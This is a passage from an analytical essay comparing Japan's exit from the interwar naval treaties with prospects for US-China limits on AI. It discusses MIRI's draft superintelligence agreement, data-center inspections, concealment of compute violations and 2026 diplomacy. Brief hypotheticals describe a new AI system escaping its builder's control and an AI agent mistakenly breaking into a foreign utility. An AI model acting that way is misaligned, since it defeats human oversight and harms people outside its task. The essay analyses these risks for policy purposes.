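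The explanation that Japan left because it expected too little American building is hard to reconcile with the congressional act of March 1934. The act authorized a fleet up to full treaty strength nine months before Japan gave notice, so Japanese officers could hardly have thought that Americans were building nothing. The explanation is also hard to combine with Pelz's, in which Japan left because it feared American building.

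The two are consistent if Japanese planners thought that the United States would build up to the treaty limits and then stop. The act gave them some reason to think so because it set those limits as its target. A Japanese admiral who believed this would expect Japan's relative strength to fall toward 60 percent if it stayed in the treaties and to rise well above that if it left. He would have been badly wrong, since by the late 1930s the United States was ordering a fleet far larger than Japan could afford.

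Proving that this was Japan's reasoning would require a staff paper from about 1934 that forecast American building after the treaties. The Maurers quote Katō Tomosaburō on Japan's inability to compete, but they quote no comparable statement from the officers who later disagreed with him. The National Interest quotes Yamamoto's letters, in which he hoped for a day when Britain and the United States would be "kowtowing to us". This shows ambition and a belief that both countries respected strength, but it includes no estimate of what Congress would do.

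Of the five explanations, Asada's best accounts for the timing. The cruiser timetable, the insult of the ratio and the hope of dominating China all existed by 1931, but Japan's policy on the treaties changed after new leaders took over the navy. The other explanations help to show why those leaders won. Resentment of the ratio made their case popular, and doubts about American resolve, if they were as common as the Maurers say, made leaving the treaties seem safe.

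### Could a better offer have kept Japan in?

Britain and the United States did not try very hard to find a compromise. In 1930 MacDonald had led the British delegation himself, and Hoover had sent his secretaries of state and the navy. In 1935 Roosevelt sent a diplomat and the chief of naval operations, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin stayed out of the talks. Dingman thinks neither government still considered a three-power limit essential to its security. Britain had made its own arrangements in Europe and was relying on Singapore, and the United States was rebuilding its fleet.

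There were hints of other terms. Time reported that Japanese correspondents in London hoped Britain might agree to a ratio of 5:4:4, with the United States and Japan equal in second place. The magazine called the correspondents overoptimistic, and it is hard to imagine any American delegate accepting that ratio. A telegram in another U.S. State Department list records that on 6 January 1936, nine days before the walkout, Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office suggested a nonaggression pact in the Pacific among Britain, the United States and Japan. The suggestion came far too late to affect the conference. A pact might have reassured a government that feared attack, but Japan had already broken a promise of this kind over Manchuria, so Britain and the United States had little reason to trust a new one.

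Whether a higher ratio would have kept Japan in the treaties depends on which explanation is right. The invented figures used for 1921 put Japan at 50 percent of American strength if Congress built and 75 percent if it did not. If Japanese leaders now saw a one-in-five chance that Congress would build, they would expect 70 percent outside the treaties. In 1921 Japan had also wanted to save money, which made a lower figure acceptable. By the mid-1930s that incentive was much weaker because, as Dingman points out, governments had learned that deficit spending, even on warships, could revive an economy, and Japan's had revived quickly. A navy that reasoned this way would have turned down 60 percent and might well have accepted 70.

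Raising Japan's capital ship ratio from 60 to 70 percent would have added only a battleship and a half, which seems a small concession for keeping the treaties. But Yamamoto and the attaché were both predicting denunciation before the talks opened, and Nagano had instructions to concede nothing, so 70 percent probably would not have been enough by then. If Ward is right, the Japanese public would have seen it as another mark of inferiority. Perhaps a treaty could have recognized Japan's equal right to arm while each navy announced a building program that kept the old proportions. That would have answered the complaint about rank, but it would not have satisfied officers who wanted more ships.

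An offer was more likely to make a difference in 1930. A clear 70 percent in heavy cruisers would have given Japan 126,000 tons instead of 108,400, a difference of fewer than two ships. Katō Kanji already regarded equality as a right and would have kept campaigning for it. But Hamaguchi could have told the navy that it had got the figure it asked for, and Katō would have found it harder to recruit officers who cared more about the 70 percent than about equality. The American negotiators could not have known that two cruisers might matter so much in Tokyo, and they also had to satisfy critics at home.

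Katō Tomosaburō's reasoning suggests that Japan should have stayed in the treaties even without better terms. He believed Japan would lose a naval race against the United States, so a ratio was valuable mainly because it limited the American fleet. A fleet 60 percent the size of a capped American one was better than one that fell further behind as Congress paid for more ships. The United States was still the richer country in 1934, so this reasoning still applied.

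One can argue that Katō Tomosaburō might have thought differently by 1934. He had accepted 60 percent in return for the freeze on bases, and longer-range ships had since made the freeze less useful. Still, ending the treaty gave up whatever value the freeze had left. The minister whose views most resembled Katō's was Takahashi Korekiyo, who was again finance minister. Takahashi told a newspaper that he would oppose higher naval spending even if Japan escaped the treaty limits. On 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walkout, rebel soldiers broke into his house and killed him in his bed.

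Katō Tomosaburō could act on his opinion because, as an admiral, navy minister and head of the delegation, he had the power to overrule his own experts. By 1934 the admirals who shared his opinion had probably retired, and the politicians who shared it lacked his authority over the navy. A better offer could have kept Japan in the treaties only if someone in Tokyo had the power to accept it.

### What does each school make of the exit?

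Two opposite readings of the treaties became common soon after the Second World War, before political scientists took up the subject. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the history of the US Navy in that war, called disarmament a delusion that had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless. Many Japanese who had lived through the defeat concluded that the treaties had served their country well. They thought Japan had prospered under the treaties and might have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals. Dingman describes both views, which correspond fairly closely to the later dispute between realists and institutionalists.

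Realists such as Dodge would see the exit as proof that a treaty can't restrain a revisionist power. In their view, Japan stayed while it was weak or had no better choice, and left when it saw an opportunity. Institutionalists would say that the limits held as long as Japan's leaders wanted a place in the existing order, including during the Manchurian crisis and the worst of the Depression. On this account, the limits ended when people with other aims took over the navy and intimidated the government.

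Realists and institutionalists make nearly the same prediction for 1934. Both expect a government that wants to overturn the regional order to leave a treaty that restrains it, whatever the treaty's rules on information or consultation. Both also expect a satisfied government to keep an agreement that saves it money. Japan's departure and the quiet years of the mid-1920s are therefore poor evidence for either school, although people often cite the departure.

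Realists and institutionalists differ over governments, such as Hamaguchi's, that dislike a treaty's terms but don't want to overturn the international order. An institutionalist would expect such a government to renew a disappointing treaty because it hoped to deal with the other powers later. A structural realist such as Mearsheimer would look for the pressure that made it sign. The evidence from 1930 supports both, since Hamaguchi warned of damage to international stability and of an arms race that Japan could not win. A more decisive case would be a similar Japanese cabinet that had to decide whether to renew without fearing American naval building, but Japan had no such cabinet in 1934.

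The treaties may also have helped to produce the leaders who ended them, a possibility that suits neither school. Dingman observes that the Washington treaty improved relations among the powers but worsened relations between governments and their own navies. Katō Kanji built his faction around opposition to the ratio, and the fight over the London treaty gave him a cause with wide appeal. If the treaties did help to produce such leaders, that would weaken the institutionalist account, in which those leaders came from outside the system and destroyed something that was working. It would also give little support to Dodge, who focuses on what treaties do to democracies and treats a hostile government's aims as settled before it signs. The treaties were probably not the main cause, because the army that seized Manchuria did not object to the cruiser ratio, and the Depression would have hurt the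 moderates anyway. But the decision to leave began in the navy, where the ratio had been the chief grievance for twelve years.

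## What does each account predict for limits between rival AI powers?

Japan's exit fits several theories partly because scholars can adjust a theory after the event. The United States and China have not agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems may become, so anyone applying the same theories to such an agreement has to predict what would happen. The table gives the predictions of four accounts. Compliance asymmetry represents Dodge's kind of realism, which includes factors inside states, and structural realism represents Mearsheimer's, which leaves them out.

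| | Compliance asymmetry | Structural realism | Institutionalism | Transparency–security trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would agree? | An American government under pressure from voters, and a Chinese one that wanted to slow American work | Both, but only if neither expected to gain by racing | Both, if each feared a disaster or a ruinous race and expected to need the other again | Neither, if checking compliance meant opening AI systems to the other |
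| To what? | Limits that hold back American companies and leave Chinese plans intact | Terms that match the existing balance of power | Small steps first, such as notice of large projects, and limits later | Rules on how states use AI, because others can see the effects |
| Who would cheat? | China | Either, if it could do so safely | Neither, while cheating would soon come out and cost it future cooperation | Either, if a hidden project would probably escape detection |
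| What would the treaty change? | American work would slow and voters would stop worrying | Very little | Each side would know more about the other and could plan for less than the worst | Both would avoid the cost of racing without having to trust each other |
| How would it end? | With a Chinese breakthrough that American leaders had been slow to expose | With a shift in the balance, after which the gainer would leave | With new leaders who had other aims | With inspections that gave one side an edge, or new methods that made cheating easier to hide |
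| Basis | Inference from the theory | Inference from the theory | Inference from the theory | The first two answers come from *Dual Use Deception*; the rest are inferences from Coe and Vaynman's model |

Structural realist predictions depend heavily on what each side expects from an arms race. Japan accepted a 60 percent ratio in 1922 because it expected to do worse without a treaty. China has no such reason to accept second place if it expects to catch up, and the United States has little reason to offer equality if it expects to stay ahead. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up.

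There is also some published evidence on who would cheat. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His evidence comes from wartime, though, when governments have stronger reasons to retaliate than they would over a violation involving a data center. Lamberth and Scharre also grant that domestic institutions can make a democracy slower to abandon a treaty that its opponent has violated, which gives compliance asymmetry a little support.

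### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI rests on two features of a technology. Distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how much an inspector would learn beyond whether a state is complying. *Dual Use Deception* applies these two measures to 24 military technologies.

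Warships were easy to distinguish from civilian ships, but inspectors would have seen other secrets in the shipyards. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so governments could admit inspectors without revealing much else.

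Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone" for arms control. It includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. The only agreement they found there is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two features combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could disclose too much.

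Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail in the same way. The evidence of a system's purpose is deep in its code, and governments will not want to show a rival that code if their other weapons and their industries use similar code. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to regulate behavior instead, though a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

Their forecast is persuasive for AI inside weapons, but it may not cover every limit on AI. They left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so they did not test the theory on chips, which most proposals would control. A limit on the size of all AI projects, civilian and military, would also remove the need to tell the two apart. But like a ban on all motor vehicles, it would sacrifice civilian benefits.

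Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments can control these chips because they are physical objects. In this respect, a large AI data center is more like a nuclear plant than a drone. But it is much less isolated than a nuclear plant, since the same building may serve banks, scientists and an army.

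A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missile freeze of 1964 failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman say it stopped because satellites had improved. If separating missiles from space rockets also helped, governments might make AI easier to monitor by keeping AI chips apart from other computers.

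### The draft superintelligence agreement

A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains such a rule. MIRI is an American group that expects superhuman AI built by present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will.

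The draft measures the training of a model by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the project beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

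Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. That treaty required navies to scrap ships, whereas existing AI models could stay in use under the draft. The draft limits the size of a single project, as the naval treaties limited the size of a single ship, but it has no equivalent of the tonnage ratio.

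Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The draft also restricts research that would make advanced AI easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. A technical body would run the system under an executive council. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

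The enforcement provisions go far beyond anything in the naval treaties. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, a country would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, signatories could impose trade restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, or in an emergency, they could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They would have to state their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the forbidden work stopped. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

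The 1930 and 1936 naval treaties let governments respond to excessive building by building more, but no naval treaty allowed anyone to attack a shipyard. Building more made sense because a navy could protect itself by matching its rival's ships. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a second AI project would add to the danger. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply with arms control mainly because they fear others will respond in kind. That threat is nearly useless here, so MIRI's draft agreement has to rely on force.

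The threat of force is more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. The council decides by consensus whether to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. As written, this rule seems to let either power block a visit to its own territory. The other could still attack its data centers based on evidence from spies, but it would be attacking a nuclear power.

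### What would inspectors learn in a data center?

An AI project is harder to follow from outside than a battleship under construction. An observer might be able to judge the size of a data center but not what its chips were doing. Finding out takes several kinds of access, all of which the draft provides for:

| What inspectors examine | What it shows about compliance | What else it may reveal |
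|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | Whether the register is accurate | A country's total computing power, and where to attack it |
| Whether the chips are training a model or running one | Whether a large training project is under way | How much military or intelligence work the site does |
| Training code and data | Whether a permitted project uses only approved techniques | Commercial secrets and methods that a rival could copy |
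| Copies of the model made during training | Whether it is developing worrying abilities | The model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does |

The last kind of access is the most dangerous for the country under inspection. A naval attaché who toured *Mutsu* could learn a good deal about the ship, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can run it with far less computing power than training it took. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data and would record who looks at what. But the technical body could still ask for copies of a model under training, and a government would have to trust that body to keep them safe. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor could remove the trade-off in principle, though each side may suspect it of favoring the other or fear that the other's spies will penetrate it.

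The register of chips raises a different problem, because rivals could use it to choose targets. Scher and colleagues want to gather the chips at a limited number of known sites partly so that other countries could disable them if their owner broke the agreement, and they see this vulnerability as a deterrent to cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, it is a reason not to sign, because a rival could also attack a country that had complied. Both could be right, since a government might refuse to reveal where its chips are for the same reason it would be afraid to cheat after revealing them.

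Cold War negotiators sometimes got around the trade-off by limiting what inspectors could measure. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed on intrusive but more limited inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

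Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar device that told two outwardly identical missiles apart by their neutrons. They argue that AI has no comparable physical test that independent experts would accept as showing in advance whether a system will do harm. This is a serious objection to limits on what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities, but chose to limit computing operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. An instrument that estimated the number of operations and revealed nothing else would be enough to check compliance with the ban on projects above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves, but say that inspectors will need physical access at first.

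One inspection would not be enough. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a government could change its software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could put bigger guns on a cruiser. Continuous monitoring would catch the change but could cause false alarms, since an army that updated its software just before a crisis might appear to be breaking the treaty.

### How large a violation could a government hide?

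Based on the draft's figures, sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴. A secret site with a hundred times as many chips, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, could reach 10²⁴ in about a week. Real projects run more slowly, perhaps at half speed, but a government could easily afford such a site and might well finish the work before anyone noticed.

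It would also gain very little. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit, and many were free to download. A project of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take the same secret site two years. Ten times as many chips would cut that to about ten weeks, but the government would then have to hide $500 million worth of them. The violations that are easiest to hide matter least, as was the case with the overweight cruisers.

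This reassurance would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a project of 10²⁴ operations could match one that had originally needed about eighty times as many. No naval architect could have made a 35,000-ton battleship eighty times as powerful in four years. The draft restricts research for this reason, but research is also the hardest thing for inspectors to monitor. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to monitor them.

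### Would anyone sign, and would they stay?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. A structural realist would therefore predict that the United States would refuse, unless its leaders thought the lead was about to disappear or the race was too dangerous to win. Dodge would expect China to want the agreement more than the United States does, since it would hold back American programs.

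Institutionalists would look for a shared interest, and MIRI proposes to build one gradually. The two governments would begin with public commitments, such as a promise not to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training projects, and only later negotiate limits. The naval powers took the opposite order, agreeing on limits in 1922 and on detailed advance notice in 1936. Starting with notice seems sensible for rivals that know less about each other's work than the naval powers did, but the early steps might succeed without ever leading to limits.

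If both countries signed and one then cheated, Dodge and Iklé would expect the leaders who had made the agreement to say as little as possible. The draft's penalties could make them more reluctant to speak. An American president would have a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive if the remedy for a violation may be an air strike on China. The draft also offers milder remedies, such as extra monitoring or the surrender of some chips, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance. Even so, small violations would probably go unpunished, as they did in the 1930s.

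The rules for leaving might cause more trouble. Under the draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Japan gave two years' notice and kept its shipyards. If its government had expected to lose them, it would have hidden what it could and started building without giving notice. The draft's rules might well keep a wavering government in the agreement, but a determined one would have good reason to cheat before it announced anything. The agreement is therefore less likely to end through lawful withdrawal than in any other way, even though that would be the least alarming outcome.

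### What changes when companies hold the technology?

Navies owned the battleships they agreed to give up and usually saved money by scrapping them, but private companies lead AI development and expect to profit from it. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies competing for first place may undervalue the national interest.

This changes the domestic politics that realists emphasize. In the 1920s Congress welcomed a reason not to spend money. If the American government signed the MIRI draft, it would have to stop companies from spending their own money, and it might have to pay them for any chips it took. Voters might still become complacent, but investors would keep telling Congress what the agreement was costing. The lulling effect should therefore be weaker than it was for battleships, and the desire to save money, which helped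 produce the 1922 treaty, would work against an AI treaty.

Dodge argues that an American government can hardly subvert an agreement on purpose, because too many people would find out. But a company could exceed the limit without telling the government, so the United States might violate an agreement that its leaders meant to keep. American employees and journalists would be more likely than their Chinese counterparts to expose such a company, though the Chinese government might find it easier to make companies obey, if it wanted them to.

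The trade-off changes the most. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian-owned sites, but a company's AI model weights and methods may be among its country's most valuable strategic assets. The United States could so find foreign inspectors more threatening in a commercial data center than at many of its army bases.

### What if a short lead is decisive?

One secret battleship would not have won a war for Japan, so its rivals could have found it late and still responded. Some people think AI is different because a system that can do AI research might quickly improve itself and leave competitors far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a six-month lead could decide the contest, monitoring that took a year to find a violation would be too slow to help.

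It would also weaken the institutionalist argument that governments keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. A government that wins permanently by cheating has no later rounds to worry about. In the earlier example of naval cheating, a year of mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side and a year of open racing was worth 1. If each year counts for nine tenths of the one before, restraint is worth 30 in total and racing is worth 10. If a successful breakthrough is worth 100 and a failed attempt leads to open racing, cheating is the better choice when its chance of success is above 22 percent.

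Structural realists would expect governments in that position to rely more on sabotage than on promises. Fujimoto and Benz describe one such arrangement, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that seeks sole dominance expects its rivals to sabotage its project. This arrangement needs no treaty, though the MIRI draft would give something similar a legal basis.

The calculation changes if the winner might not survive its victory. Suppose there is an even chance that the new system escapes control and leaves its builder with nothing. The breakthrough is then worth 50 on average, and cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. If disaster is certain, cheating is never worthwhile. The naval powers did not face this problem, because no admiral thought that a secretly built battleship would attack the country that built it.

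The MIRI draft therefore depends on what the leaders of both countries believe about the danger. If both thought that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would have little reason to build it, and inspectors would mainly guard against mistakes and reckless companies. If only one government believed this, it would keep the agreement while the other had good reason to cheat. This might look like compliance asymmetry, but the democracy could be either the government that complies or the one with reason to cheat.

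## Which predictions fit American and Chinese dealings over AI so far?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to any limit on how capable their AI systems may become. They had an understanding about nuclear weapons, a new dialogue, a promise to warn each other of serious incidents, and a spoken agreement about military decisions. These dealings can test predictions about who would agree and to what, but can barely test those about cheating.

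### Two meetings in 2024

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023 and sent delegations to Geneva the next year. Four people who attended recalled in a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report that the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned quickly to export controls, the American rules that keep the best AI chips out of China.

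Dodge's account gets about half of this right. As she would expect, China used the talks against the American policy that troubled it most. But the Chinese delegation dismissed talk of runaway AI, which a government that wanted to slow American work should have encouraged, since American companies were the closest to building such AI.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". So suspicion of arms control isn't confined to democracies. A structural realist would expect it from whichever side is behind, because a limit agreed today might keep that side in second place. Sullivan also gave another explanation, that the Chinese were more interested in using AI in their economy and found loss of control a bit abstract. If so, the two sides had no common fear, and an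 institutionalist would also have expected the talks to fail. Sullivan's account of the Chinese delegation's motives is less reliable than his account of what it did.

That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe thought rivals could accept rules about use like this one because others can see the effects, but nobody outside a nuclear command can see what software it runs. More likely, the governments agreed because neither already wanted to give a machine control of its missiles. Keohane would call that harmony, and Gray would call the agreement unimportant.

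Sullivan saw it as "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. Institutionalists expect cooperation to end when leaders with other aims take office. In this case, cooperation lapsed after an election in the United States, while China's leader stayed the same. Unofficial contact began earlier. The introduction to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates the Chinese center's work with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, to October 2019.

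### Did fear of Mythos bring them back?

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

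Institutionalists expect rivals to cooperate when both fear a disaster. The best evidence for their view so far is that an administration that had ignored the subject for more than a year took it up within weeks of seeing what one AI model could do.

The Maurers would attribute China's agreement to talk to fear of American power. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" and that some Chinese developers had said they might never catch up. Katō Tomosaburō signed a treaty after concluding the same about Japan's chances against American shipyards. But unlike Hughes, who had offered to scrap fifteen unfinished ships, the Trump administration offered to give up nothing. China's willingness to talk doesn't show whether China would accept a limit.

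The United States was not about to propose one either. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race. Structural realism predicts this reluctance in a country that expects to win.

China's aims are harder to determine. The state has steered its companies toward practical uses of AI, such as manufacturing and robots, and most people in the industry think this reflects its real priorities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described Americans as wondering whether this is "a fake out", with a secret program "hidden in the mountains somewhere". If China has no such program, a cap on the most advanced models would constrain it little and the United States a great deal, so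 it ought to be pressing for one, but it isn't. Perhaps it means to catch up, or thinks that any cap would eventually limit the practical uses it does want.

Each side also distrusts the other's reasons for talking. American officials worry that Beijing will win easier terms by claiming to be behind, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Chinese state media and commentators have argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing (Asia Times, 2026). In both accounts, a government that wants to negotiate must be weak or devious, which makes it awkward for either side to go first.

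### The September texts

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The presidents met on 24 September, and each government then published its own version of the result. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints passages from both versions together.

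| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses the ordinary term. The passages otherwise match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording, but neither sets any limits.

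The governments disagree much more about where the dialogue should lead. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A week after the summit, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), an article in the Chinese state press, proposed that the two countries use the dialogue to improve risk assessment methods and build global rules. China had already been recruiting partners, and in July it and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found an AI organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

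China, which is behind, is asking for rules that the United States refuses, as Dodge and Mearsheimer would both have predicted. But the article doesn't propose a ceiling on how capable models may become, and the restrictions it complains about are barriers to technology and trade. A Chinese government trying to trap the United States in a one-sided arms treaty would presumably ask for limits on American models.

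### What would an incident channel have to carry?

Institutionalists expected small steps first, and the channel is one. It would carry news of things that have already gone wrong, so it falls short of the notice of large training projects that MIRI wants. In that respect it is closer to the Four-Power Treaty's promise of frank communication than to the four months' warning the 1936 treaty required from navies. The White House text doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what either government would have to report.

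Specialists told VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

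Even a channel this modest faces the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power utility by mistake. A useful warning would specify which system the agent had entered and how, but this would also show China what American agents can do. If China confirmed the damage, it would reveal weaknesses in its own defenses to the United States. Triolo thinks the channel could survive a period of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

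Other sources of information may be shrinking. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable models, while the United States was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese models that anyone can download. Americans can now study those models without permission. If China stops releasing its best models, a future treaty would need more inspection to provide the information that outsiders now get from studying them.

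### What came of the November exchange?

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters coverage in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether officials held a separate technical exchange there, as they had promised in September, or whether the presidents' conversation served as one.

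Xi called for more coordination against the risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing. When asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech). Back in Washington, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (NPR report, KJZZ, 2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

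Bessent described the most definite result in a television interview, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

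This is another rule about use, as in 2024, and a rival would have great trouble seeing a violation, because an observer can see a missile but not whether an officer approved its use. The rule is also easy to satisfy without changing much, since an officer who has ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

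The two rules about use suggest a small change to Vaynman and Volpe's forecast. States may find such rules easy to accept because they give up little and nobody can check compliance, which is a worse reason than the one the theory gives. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He reasons as a structural realist would, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

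### Are chip controls leverage or a grievance?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The United States can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to relax them in return for something, and it has shown little sign of that in the AI talks. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, sums up the American position as managing risks jointly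 while keeping the technological advantage, which seems accurate.

The controls may also be losing value. Bessent reported that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China is many years behind, as he thinks, it would still gain a lot from access to better chips. But Trump conceded that if the United States won't sell chips, China will make its own. Each Chinese factory that succeeds leaves the United States with less to offer.

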